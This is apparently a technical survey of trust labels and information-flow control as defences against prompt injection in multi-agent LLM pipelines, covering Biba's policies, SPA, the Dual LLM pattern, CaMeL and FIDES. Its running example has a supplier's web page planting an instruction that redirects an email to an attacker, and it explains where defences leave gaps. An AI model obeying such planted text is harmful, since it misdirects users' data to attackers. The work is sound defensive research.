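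Secrecy and trust need separate labels, although the mathematics is the same for both. Ray (2018) points out in lecture slides on the two models that using one label for both imposes conflicting constraints, so no information can flow between classes.

### Biba's three policies in the supplier pipeline

A lattice only ranks and combines levels, so we also need a rule for what happens when a trusted agent tries to read untrusted data. Biba proposed three. To apply them to the supplier pipeline, we label the page EXTERNAL and start the Researcher at EXTERNAL too, because its job is to read the web. The Validator and the Executor start at USER, and the email tool requires USER.

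All three policies let an agent write only to things at or below its own level. They also forbid it from calling a more trusted agent, so ordinary software has to start the Validator once the Researcher has finished. The policies differ in how they treat reading.

Under strict integrity, an agent can't read anything below its own level. The Validator is at USER and the summary is at EXTERNAL, so the Validator can't read the summary, which stops both the injection and the review. The operator could start the Validator at EXTERNAL to let it read the summary, but then its approval would also be EXTERNAL, and the Executor couldn't read it. Biba acknowledged that the policy makes many objects inaccessible. But recovery is simple, because an agent that tries to read something below its level is refused and continues at the same level.

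Under the low-water-mark policy, the Validator may read the summary, but its own level falls to the meet of its old level and the summary's:

new level = USER ∧ EXTERNAL = EXTERNAL

Its approval is therefore EXTERNAL. The Executor drops to EXTERNAL when it reads the approval, so the email tool refuses its request. The attack fails even if the page has fooled every agent. But the tool would also refuse if the Executor had the manager's correct address, because the label applies to the whole agent, which has read something untrusted. Biba described the policy's behaviour as rather disagreeable. A program could lose access to files it needed by reading something untrusted, and the only remedy was to restart it.

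The ring policy lets an agent read anything and keep its level. The Validator reads the EXTERNAL summary, stays at USER and issues a USER approval. The Executor acts on that approval, and the email goes to the attacker without any agent having broken a rule. The labels no longer show that the page influenced who received the email.

Biba accepted this risk because he expected programs under the ring policy to validate what they read, and he wanted some form of program verification to ensure that they did. Lecture slides from Purdue University also describe the policy as relying on programs to process their inputs correctly. Prompt injection succeeds when a language model fails to do this, and nobody can yet verify a language model in the way Biba had in mind. A pipeline whose Executor accepts an approval just because the Validator sent it is in effect using the ring policy.

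Biba also considered a version of low-water-mark in which the levels of files fall as well as those of programs. He thought it a poor fit for computer systems because careless behaviour would bring everything down to the lowest level, and the policy would only reveal improper changes, not prevent them. Trust labels for agents come close to this version, since the labels on messages and stored values fall as agents combine them. But each sink has a fixed requirement, so the labels can block contaminated data as well as record the contamination. Denning similarly wrote that a system in which every label could change would be impractical. Biba's concern about everything falling to the lowest level still applies.

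In *LOMAC*, Fraser (2001) tested low-water-mark in practice on ordinary Linux computers. His add-on had two levels. Critical system files were high, while users' files, downloads and programs that dealt with the network were low. A high-level process that read a low file became low permanently and could no longer modify high files, even if it ran as root, the account that can normally change anything on the machine. LOMAC couldn't detect whether a bad file had corrupted a program or left it working properly, so it demoted the program either way.

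Fraser had to decide which files to mark high and which to mark low. Marking more files high would have given more protection but broken more programs. He favoured compatibility and roughly followed the boundary Linux already had between the administrator's files and everyone else's. Users would seldom notice the new restrictions, because the old ones already blocked most of the same actions. An agent pipeline has no existing boundary to follow, and its privileged agents often have to read what strangers wrote.

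### Why the number of hand-overs makes no difference

The case for containment rests on four premises:

- Every path to a sink passes through a check that compares the data's label with the level the sink requires.
- No source has a label above the trust it deserves.
- Each output has a label no higher than the meet of the labels of everything that influenced it.
- Only an authority that the attacker cannot steer may raise a label.

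The label on a piece of data x is λ(x), and the trust that a source s deserves is τ(s). The claim is that, as long as no label is raised, if s influenced x, then λ(x) ≤ τ(s), no matter how many agents handled the data in between.

For data that has only just entered the pipeline, this is the premise about sources. Now suppose the claim holds for all data that has gone through at most n hand-overs. An agent takes some of that data, y₁ to yₘ, and produces x. These inputs include the agent's instructions and anything it loads from memory. The labelling premise gives

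λ(x) ≤ λ(y₁) ∧ … ∧ λ(yₘ) ≤ λ(yᵢ) for every i

Any source s that influenced x must have done so through at least one input yᵢ, and λ(yᵢ) ≤ τ(s) by assumption. So λ(x) ≤ τ(s), and the claim also holds after n + 1 hand-overs. By induction, it holds after any number of hand-overs.

A sink that requires trust level r accepts x only if r ≤ λ(x). If it accepts x, then r ≤ τ(s) for every source s that influenced x, so no source with a trust level below r can have influenced the sink's action.

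In the supplier pipeline, the summary, the approval and the recipient can never rise above EXTERNAL if the page influenced them. The email tool requires USER, so they can't be used to send an email, no matter how many Validators the pipeline has or how many of them the injection deceives. In Lee and Tiwari's experiments, by contrast, an injection's success depended on how faithfully each agent copied it and how many agents it had to get past.

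Endorsement, the deliberate raising of a label, interrupts the chain. If the user looks at an address from the page and confirms it, the address becomes USER on the user's authority, and the argument restarts from there. The guarantee is then weaker, because an untrusted source can influence the sink, though only through something that the user or another such authority approved. If the Validator could endorse its own inputs, an attacker could raise the label by deceiving it, and the pipeline would be back to the ring policy.

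A proof in MITRE's report, almost as old as the lattice itself, shows that under both strict integrity and low-water-mark, no chain of programs and files can carry information from a lower level to a higher one. Under strict integrity, this is because each program reads only at or above its own level and writes only at or below it, so every file in the chain is at or below the level of the one before.

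Buckley and Schroeder de Witt prove a similar theorem for agents, by induction over the events in a run. Among other conditions, the software must refuse an action if the origin of any input is unknown. It must check permissions again at the moment of acting, in case they have changed, and make sure that the action it carries out is the one it checked. When someone copies a text, the software's records must keep the earlier authors. In the paper's example, a trusted employee, Ava, copies an attacker's text into a new document. If the software lists only Ava as the author, the label omits the attacker, and the software may then allow something that the attacker has no permission to do.

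The theorem doesn't show that any particular software meets these conditions. The mathematics is easy, but meeting the conditions is hard, especially when data passes from one agent's software to another's.

### Influence through choices

The labelling premise covers everything that influenced an output, not only the text copied into it. Suppose the user asks for the summary to be emailed to the manager, or to the finance director if the supplier has raised its prices. Both addresses come from the user, so software that tracked only copied text would label both USER. But whoever writes the page can determine which person gets the email.

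Denning called this an implicit flow, unlike the explicit flow that occurs when a program copies a value. To account for it, she described J. S. Fenton's idea of labeling the program counter, the part of a computer that keeps track of the next instruction. When a program enters a section that depends on a condition, the program counter takes on the condition's label, and so does everything in that section.

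SPA, the system that Girrens and Wang built, applies this idea to agents. A model called the planner writes a complete plan before any tool runs, and ordinary software then works out the label of every step. If a step s uses the values x₁ to xₙ, its trust level is

λ(s) = pc ∧ λ(x₁) ∧ … ∧ λ(xₙ)

where pc is the program-counter label. It starts at the level of the user's request. When the plan branches on a condition p, the software uses pc ∧ λ(p) for the steps inside both branches. It treats loops in the same way, using the label of the list that the loop runs through. In the example, the condition depends on the page, so pc falls to EXTERNAL in both branches. The email tool requires USER, and SPA rejects the plan before anything happens. That is rather harsh on the user, who chose both addresses and asked for the condition.

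Choices can also carry influence through something that doesn't happen. Denning illustrates this with a short program of Fenton's, in which a, b and c are each true or false:

b := false; c := false

if not a then c := true

if not c then b := true

If a is true, the program skips the change to c, so c stays false and b becomes true. If a is false, c becomes true and takes on a's label, and b stays false. Either way, b ends up equal to a but does not carry a's label.

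A pipeline can easily make the same mistake. Suppose the Validator writes a warning only when it finds something wrong, and the Executor sends the email unless there is a warning. If an injection persuades the Validator to write no warning, there is no new data to label. SPA avoids this by checking both branches in advance and preventing values created inside a branch from being used outside it. A simpler precaution would be to have the Validator always give an answer, labeled like any other output.

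These methods work on plans and programs, where software can track what each step depends on. Inside a language model's context, nobody can reliably tell which text led to which choice, so it is safest to assume that everything the model has read influenced everything it writes afterwards. This amounts to applying low-water-mark to the whole agent. SPA avoids this by never showing the planner tool results. A separate model with no tools reads the untrusted text, and its output keeps that text's label, so a summary of an untrusted email is also untrusted.

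The label also stays with the data in storage. Girrens and Wang give the example of an agent that saves an invoice's details on Monday, including an attacker's bank account number, and gets a request on Tuesday to pay the invoice. When SPA retrieves the account number, it restores Monday's label, and a payment tool that requires more trust rejects the number.

### Why reading the text is not enough

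Buckley and Schroeder de Witt prove that having a model inspect each message for signs of an attack, though simpler than using labels, cannot provide the same guarantee, however good the model is. Their proof compares two runs in which the model receives exactly the same text and request. In one run, a document in that text comes from someone with permission for the action that follows. In the other, an attacker without permission wrote the identical document. A deterministic check that sees only the request and what the model sees or produces must give the same answer both times, so it either allows an unauthorised action in the attacker's run or blocks a legitimate action in the other.

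The proof shows that no check can stop every unauthorised action and still allow all the authorised ones. Their stated conclusion, that it is impossible to guarantee that an unauthorised action never gets through, is slightly too strong, because a check that refused everything would guarantee it.

In the supplier pipeline, the sentence "send correspondence about this supplier to this address" might come from the user or from the page. A better detector wouldn't help, because the words are the same either way. Labeling the sentence with its author's name, as in Lee and Tiwari's tagging, would show which it was. But if the model then makes the decision, safety still depends on it using the label correctly.

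Buckley and Schroeder de Witt also prove a converse, that permissions and records of origin can't determine which of two permitted actions the user wants. An agent therefore still needs a model that understands the task.

### What containment leaves out

An attacker may be able to do harm with authority they already have. If the user's colleague has permission to send email from the shared purchasing account and plants an instruction to send a misleading email, a permission check will let that email through. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt explicitly exclude such cases, along with cases in which two people who each have permission work together.

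Harmful text can also go where untrusted text is allowed. The body of the supplier email has to accept EXTERNAL data, so the page's author can show the manager a false price or a link to a fraudulent website, even if the recipient's address is safe. Labels don't catch a model's own mistakes either. Costa and colleagues note that models misread requests and make unnecessary tool calls even when all their data is trusted. An address that the Executor invents after reading only the user's request would still be labelled USER.

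Finally, the argument doesn't show that any work gets done, since an email tool that refused every request would satisfy all four premises. Girrens and Wang measured how label checks affect task completion in SPA on AgentDojo, using the small model GPT-5.4-nano. Without the checks, SPA completed 53.0% of the legitimate tasks and 0.4% of 949 attacks succeeded. With the checks, no attack succeeded, but SPA completed only 29.0% of the tasks. About 53% of runs ended because a plan failed the checks, typically because it passed untrusted tool output to an action that required more trust.

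On these figures, the labels prevented four attacks but nearly halved the number of completed tasks. The comparison probably understates the labels' value, because AgentDojo's attacks are planted instructions, which a planner that never sees tool results can't follow anyway. A false account number on an invoice would easily get past such a planner. Even so, few people would accept an agent that refused so much ordinary work. Girrens and Wang suggest labelling individual fields, setting a separate requirement for each argument of a tool, and allowing endorsement after an explicit check.

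## What makes a trust lattice coarse or fine?

People who call trust labels coarse or fine may be referring to the number of levels, whether the labels distinguish between sources, or how much data shares a single label. A designer can change one of these without changing the others. For example, labelling individual fields, as Girrens and Wang suggest, would make SPA's labels finer without adding a level to the lattice.

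### Levels, principals and units

Many systems have only two levels. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes trusted and untrusted as the usual integrity levels, and *Kairos* (2026), a monitor that checks an agent's actions before they reach the outside world, uses the same two. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), a study of privacy leaks, uses three levels of secrecy, one for the person whose data needs protection, one for the agent's working memory once it has read that data, and one for outside destinations.

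A ladder of trust levels can't separate sources that deserve the same rank, however many levels it has. Suppose a pipeline deals with two suppliers, and each supplier's page may update that supplier's own delivery times but not its competitor's. Both pages are EXTERNAL, and adding a level wouldn't help, because neither supplier outranks the other. The labels have to name the individual sources, as Conflux's sets of principals do. *APPA* (2026) names people only for secrecy. Each of its labels pairs a set of permitted readers with a level from a short chain of trust levels, such as suspicious < trusted, so the labels can distinguish any two readers but not two suspicious sources.

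The unit of labelling is whatever carries one label. In lecture slides, Stephen Chong of Harvard University distinguishes coarse-grained mechanisms, which track containers of code and data such as a process or a function, from fine-grained ones, which track single values or variables. In an agent pipeline, the largest practical unit is a whole agent. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) gives each agent an integrity attribute with two possible values, because some agents come unvetted from public hubs. At the other extreme, *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) proposes checking each argument of a tool call separately. The supplier's page could then provide the body of the email but not the recipient.

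Language models make it harder to choose a unit to label. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities and security firms, points out that a program's variables have clear boundaries, while a model processes its context as a stream of tokens that doesn't show which stretches of text should share a label. The paper suggests using boundaries that the surrounding software already has, such as those between system, user and tool messages. A web agent could also label text by the site it came from. Labels assigned by message would be the same for quotations from two suppliers' sites in one tool result, but labels assigned by site would differ.

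*PerMIT* (2026), a system for protecting agents' long-term memory, has only two levels of integrity, the fewest a useful lattice can have. It is coarse by that measure, but its units are small, since each field that the user fills in becomes a separate trusted block. Trusted data also carries one of four tags, which record, for example, whether the user typed something or only confirmed it. *PerMIT* describes them as "provenance-and-reuse tags, not a finer trust ordering".

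Surveys can also blur these distinctions. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found eight academic designs for trust labels and separately recorded what each design labels and which type of label it uses. Four label data or the channels it arrives through, two label tools, and two label agents. But they list "binary" and "lattice" as alternative types, although trusted and untrusted already form a lattice. A design in the lattice category may therefore have no more levels of trust than a binary one.

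### Four sources and four sinks

An invented example shows the drawbacks of a coarser ladder. Its numbers come from counting, not from an experiment or a published system. It has four sources, one at each level of the ladder EXTERNAL < TOOL < USER < SYSTEM, and four sinks, one requiring each level. The software permits a flow when the source's level is at least as high as the level the sink requires.

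| Source | Email body (requires EXTERNAL) | Stock forecast (requires TOOL) | Email recipient (requires USER) | Agent's standing instructions (requires SYSTEM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's page (EXTERNAL) | permitted | refused | refused | refused |
| Stock database (TOOL) | permitted | permitted | refused | refused |
| User's request (USER) | permitted | permitted | permitted | refused |
| Developer's rules (SYSTEM) | permitted | permitted | permitted | permitted |

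Of the 16 pairs, the software permits 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10. Now suppose the designer merges EXTERNAL with TOOL and USER with SYSTEM, leaving two levels. If the software treats merged levels as equal, the two lower sources can reach the two lower sinks, and the two upper sources can reach everything:

2 × 2 + 2 × 4 = 12

Two of these 12 flows are unsafe. The supplier's page can change the stock forecast, and the user can rewrite the agent's standing instructions.

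A cautious designer would round the other way, treating each source as the lower level of its merged pair and each sink as requiring the higher one. The page and the database then both count as EXTERNAL and can't reach any sink, because even the email body now requires TOOL. The user's request and the developer's rules both count as USER, which is enough for the two lower sinks but not for the two upper ones, which now require SYSTEM. The software permits 2 × 2 = 4 flows, all safe, but it blocks the other 6 of the 10 legitimate flows, including the user's choice of who receives their own email.

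Merging levels therefore sacrifices either security or utility, depending on how the designer rounds. The designer can reduce the loss by deciding which of the two merged labels each sink can safely accept. The email body can accept both, since anyone may write there. The forecast and the recipient can accept only the upper label, and the standing instructions can accept neither. With the same labels as before, this permits 4 + 2 + 2 = 8 flows, all of them safe, and loses only two. Looking at what each sink needs also gives a way to work out how many labels a pipeline requires.

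### How many labels do the sinks need?

Suppose a pipeline's sinks have k different requirements, r₁ to rₖ, and these never change. When a piece of data x reaches a sink with requirement rᵢ, the only thing that matters is whether rᵢ ≤ λ(x). The software could therefore replace the label with the set of requirements that x meets:

S(x) = { i : rᵢ ≤ λ(x) }

This works only if the software can still combine the sets correctly when an agent combines data, and the definition of the meet ensures that it can. For any two labels a and b,

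rᵢ ≤ a ∧ b exactly when rᵢ ≤ a and rᵢ ≤ b

If an agent combines x and y into a result labeled λ(x) ∧ λ(y), the result's set is S(x) ∩ S(y), the requirements that both inputs meet. The software can discard the original labels as soon as data enters the pipeline, and every sink will still make the same decision, no matter how many agents handle the data.

A trust lattice needs at least one label for each distinct set of sinks that should accept a piece of data. If two pieces of data have different sets, some sink should accept one and refuse the other, so they need different labels.

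On a ladder, data that meets one requirement also meets every lower one, so the software only has to track how many requirements the data meets. Requirements that all data meets can be ignored. If k others remain, the count can be any number from 0 to k, so k + 1 levels are enough. In the example above, everything meets the EXTERNAL requirement, which leaves three requirements, and the pipeline needs all four levels. In the supplier pipeline, only the email's recipient has a requirement that some data fails, so two levels are enough, provided that the boundary is at USER.

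If the requirements don't form a ladder, meeting one may not imply meeting any other, so k requirements can produce up to 2ᵏ different sets of requirements met. Suppose one sink pays suppliers and another changes salaries. The purchasing database is allowed to influence only the first, the payroll database only the second, the user both, and a web page neither. These two requirements need 2² = 4 labels. Ten unrelated requirements could need 1,024 labels, although the software would store each one as ten yes-or-no values.

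The same reasoning applies to labels that name principals. A mailbox may hold messages from thousands of people, and any combination of them could influence a piece of data. But if an action requires everyone who influenced the data to have permission, a single mark per action records whether they all do.

It also applies to secrecy, with the order reversed. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* calls its three levels necessary and sufficient for the threats it considers. By this reasoning, the separate level for the agent's memory is necessary only if some check treats that memory differently from the private data the agent has read.

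Labels that list the actions a piece of data may steer might be easier for people to understand than ranked trust levels, but nobody seems to have tested this. Wang and colleagues suspect that people don't naturally think of data sources as carrying trust, although they readily judge whether a particular action is risky. As of April 2026, none of the 21 production systems they examined showed users trust labels.

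### When the pipeline needs more than the minimum

The minimum is enough only if the pipeline never changes, and real pipelines do. Suppose the operator adds a tool for booking couriers that accepts delivery details from the company's database but not from the web. An old note in shared memory may carry only a mark that bars it from determining an email's recipient. Web data and database data would both have that mark, so the software would have to refuse the note or find out again where it came from. The same problem arises when a source's trust changes. If a supplier's site turns out to have been hacked last month, the marks don't show which stored data it influenced.

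However, *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* warns that fine-grained rules can become rigid, because the operator may have to update them whenever a new agent or other subject joins the system.

Endorsement can also require more information. Endorsing data for a single tool is easy to record, since the software only has to add that tool's mark. *PerMIT* similarly allows data that one user has confirmed to go only to the tools covered by the confirmation. But a user might instead endorse a source, for example by telling the pipeline to trust a supplier's page for addresses. The software should then release an address that came only from that page, and keep blocking one that a stranger's email also influenced. Both addresses had the same marks before the endorsement, so the software needs their provenance to tell them apart.

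Audits also need provenance. Someone investigating a misdirected payment wants to know which page or email supplied the account number, and the label "untrusted" doesn't identify the source. A pipeline can use small labels for its checks and store a fuller record of sources alongside them.

### Labelling a process or labelling each value

The number of labels in a system is independent of how much each label covers. Operating systems that track information flow have usually labelled whole processes, while programming languages that track it have labelled individual variables. Vassena, Russo and colleagues (2019), in *From Fine- to Coarse-Grained Dynamic Information Flow Control and Back*, proved that the two approaches are equally expressive when tracking is done while a program runs. Researchers had long believed that tracking whole processes necessarily blocked more legitimate work. *Types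 for Information Flow Control* (2018) had raised the same question about systems that check a program before it runs, including whether breaking a program into extremely small computations could make up for coarse labels.

The coarse-grained system in the 2019 proof has one floating label for the running program. Put in terms of trust, if the program's label is pc and it opens a value labelled ℓ, its label changes to

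pc ∧ ℓ

As the program opens more values, its label keeps falling until it can no longer do anything useful. This is label creep, which Biba's low-water-mark policy also caused in the supplier pipeline.

The command toLabeled solves this by running part of the program in a separate compartment. The label may fall inside the compartment, say to pc′, but the program gets its old label pc back afterwards. The result leaves in a sealed package labelled pc′. A program for the supplier task could fetch the prices in a compartment, keep its label at USER, address the email to the manager and put the unopened package in the body.

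Vassena and colleagues translate a fine-grained program into a coarse-grained one by wrapping every expression in its own compartment. They show that the label at the end of each compartment matches the one the fine-grained system would have given the expression's value. For the opposite translation, they add a command to the fine-grained system that lowers the trust of everything computed in a given part of the program, so that it labels values as conservatively as the coarse-grained system does. Both translations preserve what the program does, and the researchers checked the proofs by computer.

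The theorem holds for any lattice, as long as both systems use the same one. So it doesn't establish whether two levels are as good as four, or whether levels ranked in a single order can replace labels that name principals. To be precise, a coarse-grained system also needs a programmer or an automatic translation to divide the program into compartments.

In return, coarse-grained systems are simpler. In an extended version with the same title, Vassena, Russo and colleagues (2022) found that their security proofs for fine-grained languages were 43% to 74% longer than those for coarse-grained ones. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes how labels on variables can leak information in CaMeL, a defence in which a model writes a program for the user's task and an interpreter tracks the labels of the program's variables. CaMeL updates a variable's label only when the variable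 changes, so an unchanged variable can reveal a secret while keeping its public label, as in Fenton's program.

### Does the theorem hold for a language model?

A model's context resembles the process in the coarse-grained system because everything the model reads may affect what it writes next. Garby and colleagues built a small programming language for agents on this assumption. Each value in a program has its own label, but a conversation with a model has only one, which combines the labels of all the messages sent to the model. The model's replies inherit that label.

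The language's fork command does for conversations what toLabeled does for programs. It runs part of the task in a temporary copy of the conversation, then restores the original and keeps only the labelled result. In one example, a program instructs the model once on how to extract a postcode, then forks the conversation for each of three addresses so that no address affects how the model handles the others. An operator can do the same with subagents by giving each its own context.

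Garby and colleagues prove that untrusted inputs can't change the trusted results of any program in their language, though they can affect whether the program finishes. This guarantee covers programs that run code written by the model, and it doesn't depend on the model resisting injections. So a system can treat the model's whole context as one unit and still keep its security guarantee.

The equivalence between fine and coarse labels is harder to carry over. Vassena and colleagues can put each expression in its own compartment because the program shows what each expression reads. A model's reply has no such structure. If the Executor's context contains the user's request and the Researcher's summary, and the model writes an email based on both, then labelling the two inputs separately doesn't help:

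λ(recipient) = λ(body) = λ(request) ∧ λ(summary) = USER ∧ EXTERNAL = EXTERNAL

Any word of the reply may depend on either input, so the recipient and the body get the same label. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* likewise concludes that, for now, a model's output must carry the labels of all its inputs. *Kairos* applies a similar rule to storage, where anything the agent writes inherits the combined labels of everything it has read. Within a single model call, then, fine and coarse labels are equivalent only because they are equally imprecise.

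Splitting the work between calls can restore some precision. One call could see only the user's request and choose the recipient, while another reads the summary and writes the body. The recipient would then be labeled USER. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes a related approach in CaMeL and in FIDES, the system built by Costa and colleagues. In both, the model writes its solution as code, so ordinary program analysis can trace how data moves through it.

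The translation that Vassena and colleagues proved correct leaves the program's results unchanged. But when a prompt is split, nobody can prove that two calls to a model will produce the same email as one, because each call lacks some of the original's input. And if the user asks for the email to go to whoever the page lists as the account manager, splitting the prompt won't help, because the recipient depends on the page. Even perfect fine-grained tracking would label that address EXTERNAL.

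*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests three ways to look for finer dependencies inside the model. Researchers could estimate how much information an output carries about each input, remove or alter an input and see how the model's actions change, or trace the flow of information through the model's internal workings. In the supplier case, the second method would mean rerunning the Executor without the summary to see whether it still picked the same recipient. If it did, the software might let the recipient keep the label USER. That would be useful evidence, but the case for containment depends on every label reflecting everything that influenced the data, and a few test runs can miss an influence that an attacker has carefully hidden.

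## Are two trust levels enough?

Two levels are enough for the supplier pipeline as long as the email's recipient is the only thing that needs protection. Most defences researchers have built for agents start by dividing data into trusted and untrusted. They differ in what they let a model do with untrusted data, and the later ones add distinctions that two levels can't express.

### The Dual LLM pattern

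Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting an assistant into two models. The privileged model has access to the tools and reads only trusted text, mainly the user's request. The quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools, and the designer assumes an attacker may take it over at any moment. Ordinary software, called the controller, runs the tools and passes material between the models.

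With this pattern, the supplier task would go as follows:

1. The privileged model reads the user's request and asks for the supplier's page.
2. The controller fetches the page and stores it as VAR1. It tells the privileged model only the variable's name.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of VAR1. The controller gives the page to the quarantined model and stores the answer as VAR2.
4. The privileged model asks the controller to email VAR2 to the manager, and the controller fills in the text as it sends the email.

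The page's hidden instruction may cause the quarantined model to write a bad summary. But the privileged model, which chooses the recipient, never reads the page or the summary. It handles that text through variable names. In Biba's terms, it follows strict integrity, because it can't read anything below its own level.

Willison allowed one exception. If the quarantined model only sorts text into a few fixed categories, the controller can check that its answer is one of them and then show it to the privileged model.

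He also called his solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants more complicated to build and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. An attacker might also persuade the user to copy and paste the planted text, which the assistant would then treat as the user's own.

Researchers at Google DeepMind later pointed out another gap. Suppose the user wants the summary to go to the contact person listed on the supplier's page. The privileged model calls the quarantined model to find the address, but the hidden instruction makes it return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model then sends the email to whatever address the variable holds, so the attacker has chosen the recipient without changing the plan.

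### CaMeL

CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", is Google DeepMind's attempt to close this gap. As Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, the privileged model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted version of Python. For the contact person, the program might look like this:

```
page = fetch_page(supplier_url)
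summary = ask_quarantined("Summarise prices and delivery times", page)
contact = ask_quarantined("Find the contact's email address", page)
send_email(recipient=contact, body=summary)
```

An interpreter, the software that runs the program, tracks which values came from which others, so it records that both the summary and the address came from the page. Before sending the email, it checks a policy that requires a trusted recipient, so it either blocks the email or prompts the user to approve the address. If the user had named the manager in the request, the recipient would have come from the user, and the email could have gone out with the untrusted summary in its body.

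CaMeL therefore offers two kinds of protection, only one of which comes from its policies. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes the other as control-flow integrity. Data from tools can influence which of the program's existing branches the interpreter takes, but it can't add a new step. So control-flow integrity alone permits the plan that SPA rejected earlier, in which the supplier's prices determine who gets the email.

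An operator who sets no policies has only the fixed plan for protection. In the program above, the email would then go to the attacker's address, because the plan is to send it to whatever address the page gives. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested chains of CaMeL agents with the policies off and showed that protecting each agent doesn't always protect the chain.

The policies can also draw finer distinctions than trusted and untrusted. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff et al., 2026) explains that CaMeL's capabilities record each value's sources and who may read it. A policy is a Python function that takes a tool call, its arguments and their capabilities, and allows or denies the call. An operator could write a policy that lets a supplier's page change that supplier's delivery times but not a competitor's, a rule that two trust levels could not express. CaMeL uses two levels to decide what the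 planning model may read, but it uses named sources to decide where each value may go.

*CaMeLoT* itself is an extension that checks the whole plan before any tool runs. It replaces the named sources with a ladder of four levels. In the order used here, with the most trusted last, it reads:

quarantined model's output < other tool output < user's values < constants in the plan

The bottom level has a purpose because one of the example policies treats it differently from other tool output. If the quarantined model supplied a computer's name, the agent may not disconnect that computer from the network until a separate step confirms the name.

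### FIDES

CaMeL's planner has to write the program before it sees any results. FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the planner choose one tool call at a time and react to what comes back. (Christodorescu and colleagues describe it as writing code, like CaMeL, but the planner in the FIDES paper calls tools directly.)

Every piece of data in FIDES has an integrity label, normally trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which can be a list of permitted readers. The planner's conversation also has labels, and it starts out trusted. When a tool returns a result, FIDES compares each field's label with the conversation's. If a field would lower the conversation's label, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. Otherwise the planner sees the field itself. For example, the planner might see an email's date but not its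 body.

When a value is hidden in a variable, the planner can pass the variable to a tool unread, have a quarantined model extract something from it into a new variable, or open it. Opening it lowers the whole conversation's label to that of the contents.

For the supplier task, the planner fetches the page into a variable, has the quarantined model summarise it into a second variable, and calls the email tool with the manager's address and the second variable. Hiding both results from the planner keeps the conversation trusted, so a policy that requires a trusted call and recipient but allows an untrusted body can accept the email. If the planner had read the page, the conversation would have become untrusted, as under Biba's low-water-mark policy, and the same policy would have refused the email.

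Under the two basic policies that Costa and colleagues describe, a consequential tool call must be based on trusted data, and information may go out only if everyone who would receive it is permitted to read it. Their proof about secrets covers data that the agent passes on directly, so an observer might still infer something about a secret from the order in which the agent calls its tools. Preventing that would essentially mean forbidding any tool with publicly visible effects once a tool has read a secret, which they consider too restrictive.

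### One bit from an untrusted page

Sometimes the planner's next step depends on something in untrusted text. In the price example, it depends on whether the supplier has raised its prices. FIDES can have the quarantined model answer this question while software restricts the answer to yes or no. The planner then reads the answer. The page's author can falsify it but can't use it to give the planner an instruction.

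FIDES includes the form of the answer in the label, so a policy may accept an untrusted yes or no where it would refuse untrusted free text. This gives the untrusted side several levels of its own:

(untrusted, free text) < (untrusted, choice from a list) < (untrusted, yes or no)

An untrusted yes or no and a trusted free text can't be ranked, because each is better than the other in one respect.

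The idea resembles Willison's exception for fixed categories, but it also measures how much information an answer can carry. An answer with n possible values carries at most log₂ n bits, so a yes or no carries at most one. Costa and colleagues think a single yes or no is unlikely to carry a successful injection, which seems right if the danger is a planted instruction. But a false answer may still do harm, for example by getting an attacker's invoice paid when the question is whether the invoice is genuine.

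The labels also don't count how many answers the planner has opened. Combining two yes-or-no labels gives another yes-or-no label, even though two answers carry two bits. After k questions, an attacker who controlled every answer could choose among up to 2ᵏ outcomes, so 20 questions would allow over a million. The planner writes the questions, so the attacker can't easily make it ask that many. An operator who lets such answers influence payments would still be wise to limit how many the planner opens.

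### Security and utility on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. They compared it with a basic agent that puts every tool result straight into its conversation, and ran both agents with and without policy checks. In the table, utility is the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack, and the last column shows how many injections succeeded in separate tests.

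| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful injections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 152 |
| Basic, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 0 |
| FIDES, no checks | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 21 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 0 |

The checks stopped the attacks with either agent, so hiding data in variables helps by letting the agent complete more tasks. Averaged over the four suites, FIDES with checks completed 50% of the tasks, against 42% for the basic agent with checks. With OpenAI's reasoning model o1, the advantage grew to 16 percentage points. But the basic agent without checks completed 84% using GPT-4o. The drop from 84% to 50% is hard to reconcile with Costa and colleagues' description of the loss of utility as modest.

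The zeros also need qualification. AgentDojo's own scoring recorded three successful attacks on FIDES with checks. The researchers removed cases from their counts after inspecting them by hand, for instance because the policy permitted the Slack message the attacker wanted. They also labelled as untrusted exactly the fields where AgentDojo plants injections. So the result shows that the checks work when the labels are right, but an operator wouldn't have a list of the places an attacker might use. The policies in these tests did not check tool arguments, so they would not have protected the user who asks for an email to be sent to the contact on the supplier's page. The tested planner also left out constrained answers, because few AgentDojo tasks need them.

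CaMeL's results vary much more from one report to another. *ConfGuard* (2026), which proposes a different safeguard for industrial agents, reports that CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks. It doesn't name the model or give an undefended agent's score, so the figure doesn't show how much CaMeL reduces task completion. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival defence, ran CaMeL's published code through an adapter. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but when there was no attack, CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 tasks, while SecureClaw completed 59. The adapter may have lowered CaMeL's score, and a rival has little incentive to tune it.

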